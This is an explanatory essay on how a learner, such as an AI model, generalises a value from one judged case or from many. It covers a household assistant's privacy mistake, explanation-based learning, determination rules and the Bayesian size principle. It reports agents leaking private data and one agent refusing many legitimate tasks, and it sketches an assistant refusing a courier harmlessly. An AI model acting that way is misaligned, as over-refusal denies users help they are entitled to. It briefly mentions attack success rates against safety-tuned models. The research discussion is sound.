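# Generalising a value from one labelled example or from many cases

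## What is the choice between one judged case and many?

Generalising a value means using verdicts on particular situations to judge situations that nobody has judged yet. A child who hears "that was unkind" has to do this, as does a court following an earlier ruling or a machine-learning system trained with feedback. The learner can extend the verdict on one situation to whatever resembles it, or it can collect many judged situations and look for a general statement that accounts for the verdicts. The choice has become practical because people now correct AI assistants in ordinary language, one incident at a time, and expect each correction to carry over to the next occasion.

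### One verdict, three principles

Suppose a household assistant has access to its user's messages. A private message arrives while a guest is visiting, and the assistant reads it aloud. Afterwards the user tells the assistant that this was wrong.

The incident is a *case*, one particular situation that a learner sees or has to judge. The user's "wrong" is its *label*. What the user hopes to pass on is a *value*, a standard that guides verdicts and choices across many situations. A *principle* puts such a standard into words: it is a general statement of which cases get a verdict, and a learner can apply it without consulting past cases. At least three principles fit the incident:

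- do not read private messages to guests;
- do not reveal confidences;
- do not disclose any personal fact.

If a private message counts as a confidence, the second principle forbids everything the first does, and the third forbids everything the second does. All three forbid what happened with the guest, but they differ on other cases.

| New situation | No private messages to guests | No confidences | No personal facts |
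|---|---|---|---|
| Reading another private message to another guest | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Telling a guest about a diagnosis that the user mentioned in confidence | no verdict | wrong | wrong |
| Giving a courier the user's surname so that he can hand over a parcel | no verdict | no verdict | wrong |

Suppose the user had the second principle in mind. An assistant that settled on the first will tell guests about the diagnosis. This is *under-extension*, failing to apply the verdict to a case it should cover. An assistant that settled on the third will send the courier away. This is *over-extension*, applying the verdict to a case it should not cover.

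When several generalisations fit the data but disagree on new cases, the learner faces a problem called *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to whole training procedures. A procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain, and such predictors can behave very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes a measure based on the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions *out of distribution*, meaning on cases unlike those in training. By that count, at least three generalisations fit the user's single verdict.

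When several generalisations fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one a learner adopts. This is called the learner's *inductive bias*. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, point out that data never settle how to treat unseen cases, so every learner has such a bias, whether or not anybody designed it. In the household assistant, it might be a preference for short principles, or a tendency to give more weight to who is listening than to what the message contains.

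### Why over-extension is a real error

The assistant cannot stay on the safe side simply by adopting the broadest principle. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy consists in information flowing according to the norms of the context in which somebody shared it. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) point out in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* that the same disclosure may therefore be appropriate in one context and inappropriate in another. If the assistant tells the courier nothing, it breaks no confidence, but the user misses a parcel.

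Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, built tests that count both errors. Each of their 117 scenarios gives a computer-use agent (an AI system that operates a person's applications) some items it must pass on and others it must withhold. Twelve of fifteen agents disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios. The researchers had searched for scenarios likely to provoke leaks, so these figures can be used to rank the agents but not to estimate how often leaks happen in real use. One agent leaked in only 18.8 per cent of scenarios, but it refused 41.9 per cent of the tasks and supplied all the required information in only 44.4 per cent.

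A single correction can spread too far in the same way. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" and found that simply adding the sentence to a model's prompt also changed its behaviour where the feedback didn't apply. They distinguish prompts inside the scope of the feedback, prompts far outside it, and "near-scope" prompts, which look similar to those inside the scope but should get the old behaviour. For the household assistant, a near-scope case would be the message "tell Anna I'm running late" when Anna is the guest.

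Evidence on stored preferences supports the same conclusion. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, asked language models whether a remembered preference was relevant to a new request, such as whether a liking for strongly rhythmic music mattered when the user wanted something to fall asleep to. When the preference should have been ignored, people answered correctly 86 per cent of the time and four models between 6 and 38 per cent, even though the prompt instructed the models to check for relevance. In their written replies, the models rarely made the opposite error of neglecting a relevant preference. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so later systems may do better. Still, the results suggest that under-extension is a smaller concern than over-extension for assistants that carry a list of past preferences into every conversation.

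### How many cases, and what the learner does with them

How many judged cases a learner has is a separate question from whether it reasons from them by analogy or by principle. *Analogy* means giving a new case the same verdict as an old one because the two are alike in ways the learner thinks matter. Learners use both analogy and principle with one case and with many, though it is natural to associate analogy with a single case and principle with a large collection.

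| | One judged case | Many judged cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Analogy** | The assistant keeps a second private message to itself because a guest is again in the room | The assistant compares a request with sixty earlier verdicts and copies the verdict on the most similar ones |
| **Principle** | The assistant concludes from the one incident that it must not reveal confidences | The assistant works out from hundreds of verdicts that what counts is whether the sender expected only the user to read the text |

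Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, compare the two kinds of analogy in a setting close to the running example. They used a survey in which people judged whether a smart-home voice assistant may share information, such as the content of an email, with the user's partner. Their system, ARIEL, searches for an earlier verdict that settles the new request. For example, a user who let a bank have her full Social Security number to open an account has implicitly allowed it to have part of the number for the same purpose. ARIEL compares only requests that differ in a single respect, uses a language model to rank the two differing values (by sensitivity, say, or by how much the user trusts the recipient), and takes a vote if several precedents apply. The step from the old case to the new one is an analogy from one case, though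 the ranking draws on general beliefs.

The rival method put sixty of the user's verdicts into a language model's prompt and left the model to work out which were similar to the new request. The researchers sampled twenty errors from a version that wrote out its reasoning and found that fourteen came from false comparisons, such as treating housemates like close friends or parents. ARIEL did better overall. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 87.2 on requests that users had approved, against 81.8 for the rival (both are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, out of 100). But ARIEL's score excludes the 1,203 of 5,000 requests that it left for the user to decide. On the requests that ARIEL did answer, the rival scored 87.0, so nearly all of ARIEL's advantage in this setting came from recognising which new requests could be decided from earlier verdicts.

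A learner can derive a principle from one case if it can explain the case. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. An observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. The second value bears on many choices unrelated to vaccination.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a procedure for deriving principles from many cases. It starts with pairs of texts, each labelled with the one somebody preferred. A language model proposes principles that would explain the choices, and the procedure groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and then tests and filters what remains. A list is good if a language model can use it to reproduce the original choices. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues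 (2026) examined how far such lists determine a judgement. A model that used the list to judge new pairs matched the human choice 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for chance. When they replaced the model's judgement with a simple majority vote among the same principles, the two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of pairs. Different models also derived different lists from the same data and reproduced the choices about equally well. Because a label records a choice but not the reason for it, collecting more labels may not reveal the reason.

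Keeping the two questions apart also helps in reading experiments. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared long, code-like safety rules with a short rule plus illustrative cases for teaching a model which requests to refuse. They *fine-tuned* an already trained model, LLaMA-3-8B, meaning they trained it further on a small, chosen set of data. One automated attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time against the version trained with the long rules and 30 per cent of the time against the version trained with cases, which was also more helpful with harmless requests. This is some evidence for cases over detailed rules, but not for few cases over many, since both versions learned from the same collection of requests.

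### The opening argument for each side

An assistant can draw an analogy from one case as soon as the user has judged it, which helps if the next guest arrives before she has judged a second incident. Stephan and colleagues note that writing one sentence of feedback also takes far less work than assembling a corpus of preferences. With a single case, the assistant can store details such as who was in the room, who had sent the message and that it spoke the text aloud. A principle leaves out most of these details, and may leave out the one that mattered. People may also find it easier to agree on a case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes researchers who want to align AI systems through cases because people can agree on a particular verdict when they could not agree on a principle. For example, the user and her partner may both condemn the reading aloud, she because it betrayed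 the sender and he because guests should not hear household business.

One reason to draw a principle from many cases is that any single verdict may be a slip. A participant in the smart-home survey refused to share bank details for making transactions, then approved the same sharing with no purpose given. Across many verdicts such slips can cancel out, unless they all err in the same direction. Many cases also show which features matter, as an example from Dasgupta and colleagues illustrates. A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep", and must then name a green circle. Colour and shape fit the labels equally well. If the learner also sees a purple diamond labelled "fep", diamonds have carried both labels, so shape cannot decide the label and the green circle must be a "dax". The extra case helps only a learner that looks for a rule. One that judges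 by overall similarity remains undecided, because a purple diamond has nothing in common with a green circle. For the household assistant, the extra case might be a shopping list that it read to a guest without anyone complaining, which would show that a guest's presence is not enough to make reading aloud wrong.

### Why values are harder than objects

The same logic applies to a program that learns to recognise cats in photographs, and its labels also record human judgement. But another thousand photographs are easy to find, and people disagree less about cats than about conduct. *Say Something Else* (2026) cites research in which people often disagreed about what counts as a violation of privacy, depending on their experiences and preferences. In the smart-home data, GPT-5 without any information about the individual user scored 27.1 on the requests that users had approved. A summary of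 what most people find acceptable raised this to 58.4, and sixty of the user's own verdicts raised it to 79.0. A large collection of cases from other people can thus average away the differences that the learner needs to know about.

The other difficulty is that many outcomes people care about never show up in their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. His example is that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. He treats a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. People communicate their attitudes to only some of the outcomes they care about, and a learner that gets all of those values right may still be wrong about the rest. Statistics can help predict some of the missing values.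 Spotify, for example, predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like from the tastes of other listeners. This works less well where the value depends on personal circumstances, and it cannot work for an outcome without precedent, such as a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe. The problem also matters more as a system becomes able to bring about more kinds of outcome.

De Font-Reaulx's remedy is to infer values from other values. Most people mind scorpions because they mind being stung. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as whatever worth it has in itself, plus its impact on each further outcome *x* that the person cares about. In the simplest version the impact works out as

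impact of *o* on *x* = [V(*x*) − V(not *x*)] × [P(*x* given *o*) − P(*x* given not *o*)],

where V is the person's valuation and P the probability that the person assigns. If being stung is worth −100 compared with not being stung, and the person thinks that a scorpion in the bedroom raises the chance of it from 0 to 0.2, the scorpion has a value of −20, and nobody needed to observe an encounter with one.

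The calculation needs the person's deeper values and beliefs as inputs. The values and beliefs that bear on scorpions are much the same in everyone. Users differ much more in what they fear from having a message read aloud, and the fear may rest on a mistake. De Font-Reaulx raises that problem with a smoker who falsely believes that smoking is harmless. He leaves open whether an AI should serve the smoker's actual wishes or those the smoker would have if he knew the truth.

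## When can a single case justify a general judgement?

People often generalise from one observation, yet often refuse to generalise from thousands. John Stuart Mill asked why in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (first published in 1843), and wrote that whoever can explain the difference "has solved the problem of induction". When a chemist announces the properties of a new substance, people who trust the chemist accept that every other sample will behave in the same way. They wait for the experiment to be repeated only if they doubt that the chemist did it properly. But even if every crow on record were black, the report of one reliable witness who had caught a grey crow in an unexplored region would outweigh the whole record.

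The number of observations cannot explain why a single case sometimes justifies a general judgement. Europeans saw only white swans for about three thousand years and wrongly concluded that all swans are white. They rightly concluded that all human heads grow above the shoulders, though their evidence for this was slightly worse because the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported exceptions. Mill thought most people would find it easier to believe in an oddly coloured bird than in a man with his head below his shoulders, because they already have views about which properties vary within a kind. He held that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and "the only difficulty is, to find what description". The household assistant has the same difficulty in choosing among its three principles.

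Mill also held that all inference runs from particulars to particulars, and that general propositions are a record of such inferences. Someone who knows that various people have died can conclude that the Duke of Wellington is mortal without first stating that all men are. But Mill added that if the evidence justifies the conclusion about the Duke, it also justifies the conclusion about all men. An analogy therefore needs as much support as a principle. If the incident with the guest justifies keeping the next message private, it also justifies a rule for every message like it in the respects that matter.

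### Beliefs about what varies

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, quote Mill's question and argue that beliefs about variability are a large part of the answer. They asked 46 University of Michigan students to imagine exploring a little-known island and encountering a bird called the shreeble, a member of a people called the Barratos, and a rare element called floridium. Some students read about one specimen of each, others about three or twenty. All the specimens in a sample shared a property, and the students estimated what percentage of the whole population had it.

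For the electrical conductivity of floridium, the colour of its flame and the skin colour of the Barratos, the most common estimate was 100 per cent, even after a single specimen. Twenty obese Barratos or twenty blue shreebles led to less extreme estimates than one piece of floridium. The students also gave reasons, which the researchers sorted by whether they appealed to uniformity or to variation. (The remaining reasons mostly restated the evidence.)

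| Property | Students citing uniformity, and their average estimate | Students citing variation, and their average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 (98%) | 8 (82%) |
| Floridium burns green | 31 (97%) | 6 (82%) |
| Barratos are brown | 31 (98%) | 8 (80%) |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 (96%) | 19 (78%) |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 (95%) | 22 (75%) |
| Barratos are obese | 5 (79%) | 31 (53%) |

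Sample size made a clear difference only for obesity, the property that students most often expected to vary. The colour of shreebles showed a weaker trend in the same direction, which could have been chance. The experiment was small and its populations were invented, but it supports the view that people look for more cases when they expect variation and otherwise generalise from one.

Such expectations can be wrong, and they are easy to shift. In another experiment, Nisbett and colleagues showed 115 students videos of young men making choices, such as between rock and classical music, and asked them to estimate how many of 100 others would choose the same. Half of the students had first listed the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university the men supposedly attended, which made the student body seem more uniform. These students generalised more from the same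 videos. A learner's confidence in a single case can depend on what it was thinking about beforehand.

How much a value can be expected to vary depends on whose judgements the learner wants to predict. People in the smart-home survey differed widely, so one user's complaint is weak evidence about what another household would mind, though it may be much better evidence about what the same user will say of the next private message.

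### Generalising by explaining the case

Someone who believes that a property is uniform still has to decide which features of the case to generalise over. In the 1980s several computer scientists built programs that chose these features by explaining why an example belonged to its category. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) gave the approach a common form in *Explanation-Based Generalization* and contrasted it with *similarity-based generalisation*, in which a program looks for features that many examples share.

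An explanation-based program needs four inputs:

- a *goal concept*, which defines what the program is to learn to recognise;
- a *training example*, which is one instance of that concept;
- a *domain theory*, a set of rules and facts from which the program can explain why the example is an instance;
- an *operationality criterion*, which lays down the terms that the learned definition may use.

The operationality criterion requires the program to express the goal concept in features that it can readily check. Without this criterion, the task would be trivial because the program could return the goal concept as its answer.

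The program then *explains* the example by proving from the domain theory that the example satisfies the goal concept. Next, it *generalises* by working back through the proof to find conditions under which every step would still hold.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a program that learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. The goal concept, SAFE-TO-STACK, counts *x* as safe to stack on *y* if *y* is not fragile or *x* is lighter than *y*. In the training example, a red box stands on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, and the two objects have different owners. The domain theory contains these rules and facts:

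- an object's weight is its volume times its density;
- an object is lighter than another if its weight is less;
- an end table weighs 5, by default;
- 0.1 is less than 5.

The learned definition may mention features used to describe the example, such as colour, volume and density, and simple comparisons such as "less than".

To explain the example, the program calculates that the box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The default rule gives the end table a weight of 5. Since the box is lighter than the table, it is safe to stack on it. The proof uses the volume and density of the box and the fact that the object underneath is an end table. It doesn't use the colours, the owners or the fact that the upper object is a box, so the program drops these.

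The program now knows which features matter but not which values they may take. A rule that applied only to objects with a volume of exactly 1 and a density of exactly 0.1 would rarely be useful. So the program starts again from the conclusion, with *x* and *y* in place of the two objects, and works out what would be sufficient at each step:

1. *x* is safe to stack on *y* if *x* is lighter than *y*.
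2. *x* is lighter than *y* if *x* weighs *w*₁, *y* weighs *w*₂, and *w*₁ < *w*₂.
3. *x* weighs *v* × *d* if it has volume *v* and density *d*, and *y* weighs 5 if it is an end table.

Putting the weights from step 3 into the comparison in step 2 gives the learned rule:

**If *x* has volume *v* and density *d*, *v* × *d* < 5, and *y* is an end table, then *x* is safe to stack on *y*.**

The rule applies to objects quite unlike the red box. Something with a volume of 20 and a density of 0.2 weighs 4 and passes, whatever its colour. At a density of 0.3 it would weigh 6 and fail. A similarity-based program would have trouble finding the condition *v* × *d* < 5, because such programs usually try simple features before complex ones, and there are a great many simple features. One that Mitchell and colleagues mention is whether the two owners are of different sexes.

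The learned rule is narrower than the goal concept. It does not cover putting a heavy box on a sturdy workbench, because the proof relied on the box in the example being lighter than the table, not on the table being sturdy. Explaining one case helps keep irrelevant features out of the rule, but the rule can still miss cases that are acceptable for a different reason.

Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, describes a student who learns by watching a teacher play hearts, a game in which players try not to win tricks containing hearts. Another player has led the eight of hearts, and the teacher, who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts, plays the seven. The student reasons that it is best to lose this trick and to get rid of high cards, and that the seven is the highest heart sure to lose. She concludes that when a trick contains hearts, she should play the highest legal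 card that is sure to lose. Under this rule, the card to play two tricks later is the eight of spades, whereas someone who judged by resemblance might have looked for a seven. However, Ellman notes that the literature on explanation-based learning cited no experimental evidence that people learn from single examples.

### What the label contributes

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that in principle their method does not need a training example. The rule about end tables already follows from the goal concept and the domain theory. The example identifies which of the many consequences are worth working out. A program that derived a visual description of cups from their function alone would have to work through every possible design, including cups nobody has made. Working out a consequence can still be valuable. Somebody who has just learned the rules of chess does not know the best strategy,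 even though the rules imply it.

This limits what the method can do for values. The stacking program started with a definition of safety, which the box on the table did not confirm. The household assistant has no such definition and is trying to learn what its user cares about from the word "wrong". If it already knew that she objects to betrayed confidences, it could use the incident to learn which observable facts amount to a betrayal, such as a guest within earshot. Without that knowledge, any of the three principles from the opening example can serve as the goal concept, and each yields a valid proof that reading the message aloud was wrong. The explanation rules out irrelevant details such as the colour of the guest's coat, but it does not decide between the principles.

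A learner in this position needs background knowledge that leaves the verdict open. Davies and Russell (1987), in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, describe knowledge of that kind. In their notation, an analogy infers that a target case has property *Q* because it shares a property *P* with a source case that has *Q*. Sharing a property is plainly not enough, since two messages may both arrive on a Tuesday. The missing premise is what Davies and Russell call a *determination rule*, which states that one set of variables determines the values of another. In its simplest form, *P* determines *Q* if

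for all cases *x* and *y*: if *P*(*x*) = *P*(*y*), then *Q*(*x*) = *Q*(*y*).

For example, a traveller who knows that people in the same country drive on the same side of the road needs to see only one ordinary car keeping left to conclude that other drivers there keep left too. She could not work out which side they use from the rule alone, and without the rule, the driver she saw might be an exception.

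*Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) argues that determination rules justify the analogy without making the source case redundant. A traveller who knows that everyone in a country drives on the same side still needs to see a car to learn which side it is. Similarly, the students in Nisbett's experiment had no idea what colour floridium would burn, but most believed that one sample would settle it. For probabilistic reasoning, the paper offers a statistical counterpart of determination, called "uniformity".

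Suppose the household assistant knows that, for this user, whether it is wrong to read a message to a guest depends only on what the sender expected. If the sender of the first message expected only the user to read it, the assistant can apply the user's verdict on that message to every other message sent with the same expectation. For messages whose senders didn't mind who heard them, it needs a second verdict, such as the user's lack of complaint when it read out the shopping list.

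The assistant also has to identify the right determining variables. If it leaves out one that matters, it will apply the verdict to cases where it doesn't hold. If it adds unnecessary ones, such as the sender's name, the hour and the identity of the guest, its analogies will be valid but will almost never apply. ARIEL avoided some of this difficulty by comparing only requests that differed in a single respect.

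People usually learn from other cases which features determine an outcome. Mill regarded even the belief that nature is uniform as a generalisation from earlier, narrower ones. The chemist can rely on one sample because chemists have examined many other substances and found that samples of the same substance agree. An assistant might likewise learn from many users that a sender's expectations tend to matter, and then need only one verdict to learn how a particular user feels about them.

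### The argument for comparing examples

By the mid-1980s, the success of explanation-based programs had cast doubt on the older, similarity-based approach. If a program could justify a generalisation from one example, there seemed to be little reason to search many examples for similarities that might be coincidences. Lebowitz (1986) defended similarity-based learning in *Not the Path to Perdition*, whose title alludes to a warning by the naturalist Stephen Jay Gould about people's delight in patterns. Lebowitz agreed that causes are worth finding, but he argued that a learner often can't find them directly.

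Constructing a full explanation requires a complete theory of the domain and enough computing power to use it. Researchers had shown that explanation-based methods worked in areas with complete theories, such as logic circuits, integration problems and chess, but most real situations are noisy and only partly understood. Lebowitz added that nearly all the explanation-based programs of the time assumed error-free input. This assumption is serious when the input includes human verdicts, because a program can construct a flawless explanation for a verdict that the user gave by mistake.

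Lebowitz's program, UNIMEM, worked without a causal theory. When it compared descriptions of Columbia and Carnegie Mellon, it kept the features they shared, such as being private, urban and expensive. It averaged values that were close and dropped those that differed greatly, such as the state. UNIMEM could not explain why private universities might be expensive, though a person could suggest that they receive less government money and so have to charge higher fees.

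The example illustrates Lebowitz's main reason for trusting similarity. A consistent cause produces consistent effects, so some of the similarities a learner notices will come from the mechanisms it wants to understand. He cited climate researchers who had found in more than a century of records that the worst African droughts often came in years with El Niño, a warm Pacific current. They could not yet explain the connection, but they knew where to look for an explanation. Coincidences can still mislead a learner. Lebowitz once received the same boarding number on both legs of a return flight and noticed it at once, although it almost certainly meant nothing. He argued that a learner can reduce the effect of such coincidences by refining its generalisations over time.

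He also argued that the two methods complement each other. Mitchell and colleagues describe how UNIMEM was being used to search congressional voting records for patterns, such as Midwestern representatives supporting farm subsidies. The program then tried to explain each pattern using its knowledge of the domain. The generalisations come from many cases, and the explanations help to remove the accidental ones.

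The learner can also reverse the order, explaining each example first and then comparing the explanations. Flann and Dietterich (1989), in *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, tested this on chess concepts such as the "knight-fork", in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. The program's domain theory defined a broad concept, and the program had to identify a narrower one from positive examples. An assistant is in a similar position when it has a general notion of betrayal and must find out which betrayals its user minds.

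In Flann and Dietterich's study, generalising from the explanation of a single example rarely produced the correct definition. An existing method that used explanations of several examples did little better, and the success of both methods depended heavily on how the programmer had written the rules of the domain theory. Their new method, *induction over explanations*, identified similarities among the explanations. It found the correct concepts from few examples and depended much less on how the rules were written. A proof from a broad theory shows why an example falls under the broad concept, but not whether the teacher meant something narrower. Several examples can provide evidence of a narrower meaning, because their explanations may share features that the broad concept does not require. (The size principle supports a related inference from the fact that all the examples fall within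 a narrow class.) The study covered one program and one game, so it shows that explanations can reduce the number of cases needed, but not by how much in other fields.

### When the background knowledge is wrong

A single case can justify a general judgement if its label is correct, the learner's description of the case includes the features that matter, and the learner knows that those features determine the verdict. The household assistant could fail on any of these. The user might have complained because she was tired, or the assistant might have kept no record of who sent the message. A mistake in the background knowledge is the hardest failure to notice, because the learner will still produce a generalisation with a justification that looks sound.

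The stacking example contains such a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues point out that its domain theory can assign two weights to the same end table, one from the default rule and one from its volume and density. Suppose an end table has a volume of 10 and a density of 0.2, so it weighs 2. A box weighing 3 is heavier than the table but still satisfies the learned rule, because 3 is less than the default weight of 5. The rule doesn't use the table's actual weight because it was derived from a proof that used the default. If the table is fragile, the program will classify an unsafe stack as safe.

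Sometimes the theory is incomplete. No theory of economics can prove why one company's shares doubled in a year, but a weak theory may still indicate that the company's cash reserves are relevant and its president's middle initial is not. Mitchell and colleagues think such partial knowledge could still guide generalisation, although it no longer guarantees the result. A learner with such knowledge can use one case to shortlist principles, but it needs further cases to choose among them.

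*Explanation-Based Learning* (DeJong and Mooney, 1986) discusses an error that can arise even when each part of an explanation is reasonable on its own. An earlier program had learned to recognise cups by explaining one example with the help of familiar objects. It concluded that the cup could be lifted because it had a handle, like a suitcase. By that reasoning, a small pail with a suitcase handle over the top is also a cup, even though the hand holding the handle would get in the way of drinking. Adding "can be drunk from" to the definition does not solve the problem, because the program would still check lifting and drinking separately. Moral considerations can interact in the same way. For example, it may be fine to read a message aloud and fine to have a guest in the room, but not to do both at once.

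DeJong and Mooney thought a program should not try to foresee every such interaction, since it would spend most of its time ruling out unlikely ones. They proposed that it work with a simplified theory and use its failures to correct it. When somebody tries to drink from the pail, the program can go back through its proof, find that the position of the handle causes the trouble, and narrow the concept at that point. They knew of no program that yet did this. The household assistant could correct itself similarly if it had stored its reasoning along with its rule. Suppose it had forbidden all personal disclosures because it assumed that any disclosure harms the user. When she complains about the missed parcel, it could trace the refusal to that assumption and revise it while still keeping her messages from guests. The correction depends on a second judged case, her complaint.

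## What does each further case add?

A further case such as the missed parcel can rule out a principle at once. Suppose instead that the user objects to a second private message being read to a guest, and then to a third. All three candidate principles (no private messages to guests, no confidences, no personal facts) still fit everything she has said, but most people would begin to suspect that she minds about messages in particular. Bayesian accounts of generalisation explain when this suspicion is reasonable and how strong it should be.

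### Weighing the candidate principles

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard analysed the simplest version of the problem, in which a learner has one example and must judge one new item. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient with a hormone level of 60, on a scale from 0 to 100, is healthy. The healthy levels form some unknown range that includes 60. Most of the ranges that include 60 also include 62, but few include 90, so the doctor should be more confident that 62 is healthy. Shepard's argument offered a reason why generalisation falls off roughly exponentially as items become less similar to the example, a pattern he had observed in many experiments with animals as well as people.

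The same reasoning works for principles once the learner treats each one as the set of situations it covers. The learner gives every candidate *h* a *prior*, a probability that expresses how plausible the candidate was before any verdicts came in. It then works out the *likelihood*, which is how probable the observed cases *X* would be if *h* were the user's principle. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results for all candidates add up to 1, gives the *posterior*, the learner's new degree of belief:

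P(*h* given *X*) = P(*X* given *h*) × P(*h*) ÷ [the sum of this product over all candidates].

The learner judges a new situation by adding up the posterior probabilities of the candidate principles that cover it, so it never has to choose just one.

Extra cases have their effect through the likelihood. If the cases are a random sample of the situations that a principle covers, and it covers |*h*| of them, each has a probability of 1/|*h*|. For *n* independent cases that all fall under the principle,

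P(*X* given *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ,

and if any case falls outside it, the likelihood is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the *size principle*. A broad principle spreads its probability over many situations, so it predicts any particular one less strongly, and its disadvantage grows with each case. Xu and Tenenbaum compare the inference to noticing a "suspicious coincidence". If the user objected to every disclosure of a personal fact, it would be odd for her first three complaints all to concern private messages.

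Suppose the assistant gives equal priors to its three principles, which cover 10, 50 and 250 situations. After one verdict the likelihoods are 1/10, 1/50 and 1/250, a ratio of 25 to 5 to 1. Dividing each number in the ratio by their total, 31, gives the first row below. Three verdicts cube the ratio, to 15,625 to 125 to 1.

| Situations judged wrong so far | No private messages to guests (10) | No confidences (50) | No personal facts (250) | Probability that the true principle covers telling a guest about the diagnosis |
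|---|---|---|---|---|
| One private message | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Three private messages | 0.992 | 0.008 | under 0.001 | 0.008 |
| One private message and two other confidences | 0 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 1 |

The second and third rows support different principles with equal confidence. They rest on the same number of verdicts but differ in the spread of their cases. The doctor's problem shows how spread and number combine when we compare the shortest range that includes all the healthy patients with one that extends 10 units further at each end. If three patients have levels of 30, 50 and 60, the longer range is (30/50)³ = 0.22 times as likely as the shorter one to produce them. If their levels are 52, 57 and 60, the ratio is (8/28)³ = 0.02. With eight patients whose levels span 52 to 60, it drops to 0.00004.

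Some theories of generalisation don't have this consequence. In standard models of *exemplar-based generalisation*, a learner judges a new case by its overall similarity to stored ones, and every stored case adds some similarity. A third complaint about a private message would then make the assistant slightly more inclined to keep the diagnosis to itself, whereas under the size principle it would make the assistant less inclined to. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, point out that the leading models of categorisation and generalisation differ qualitatively, although the two problems are closely related.

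### How the cases reached the learner

The size principle assumes that the cases come from the situations that the user's principle covers, which psychologists call *strong sampling*. A user who gives three examples of what she means comes close to this. Under *weak sampling*, cases turn up for some other reason and the user only labels them. Every principle that agrees with the labels then has a likelihood of 1, however many situations it covers.

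In the household assistant example, weak sampling leaves each principle with a posterior of one third after one private message, and still one third after three. The probability that the diagnosis is covered stays at two thirds. Complaints about two other confidences would eliminate the narrowest principle and leave the other two at one half each. Under weak sampling, a further case can rule out principles but cannot change the relative probabilities of those that remain.

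Corrections often look more like weak sampling, because the assistant's own conduct determines what the user can complain about. If the assistant has only ever had messages to read aloud, three complaints about messages are no evidence about diagnoses. Many cases are less extreme. Suppose the user objects to all breaches of confidence, but nine in ten of the assistant's breaches involve messages because messages arrive all day. Three message complaints in a row are then 0.73 times as likely under her principle as under the narrowest one (0.9³). If all 50 situations came up equally often, the figure would be 0.008. An assistant that wrongly assumed they did would become almost certain of the wrong principle. It therefore needs to record how often it had the chance to make other mistakes, as well as the mistakes it made.

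### One labelled object or three

Word learning is a good way to test the size principle because a teacher explaining a word usually picks examples of it. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles and introduced a puppet who spoke another language. In some trials the students saw one object with an invented name, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep". In others they saw three objects, which were either near-identical (three Dalmatians), members of one familiar kind (a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt) or members of a broad class (a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig). The students then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs. Two further experiments each tested 36 children aged three or four, using toys.

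The table gives the percentage of matching objects that participants accepted, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles. The children's figures come from the last experiment.

| Labelled examples | Adults: others of the familiar kind | Adults: others of the broad class | Children: others of the familiar kind | Children: others of the broad class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
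| Three near-identical objects | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Three of one familiar kind | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three of a broad class | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

After seeing two more Dalmatians, adults were far less willing to call other dogs feps, although nothing they saw ruled out other dogs being feps. The first experiment with children produced a similar but noisier pattern, and it left open whether the children were responding to the number of objects or to how often they heard the word. In the last experiment, the researchers therefore named the single object three times and each of the three objects once. The difference between one and three examples remained, so hearing the name again did not have the same effect as seeing another object. By the same logic, an assistant should not treat three complaints about one incident as three cases.

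These results fit the size principle, but other evidence suggests that size is not the only factor. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* describes an experiment with strings of syllables that followed two rules, one about repetition and the other about the first or last syllable. Each rule allowed the same number of strings, so the size principle favoured neither, but participants learned the rule about the first or last syllable better. The paper attributes the difference to simpler mechanisms of perception and memory. A learner may therefore miss the right principle because other patterns are easier to notice.

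### Moral rules from a few violations

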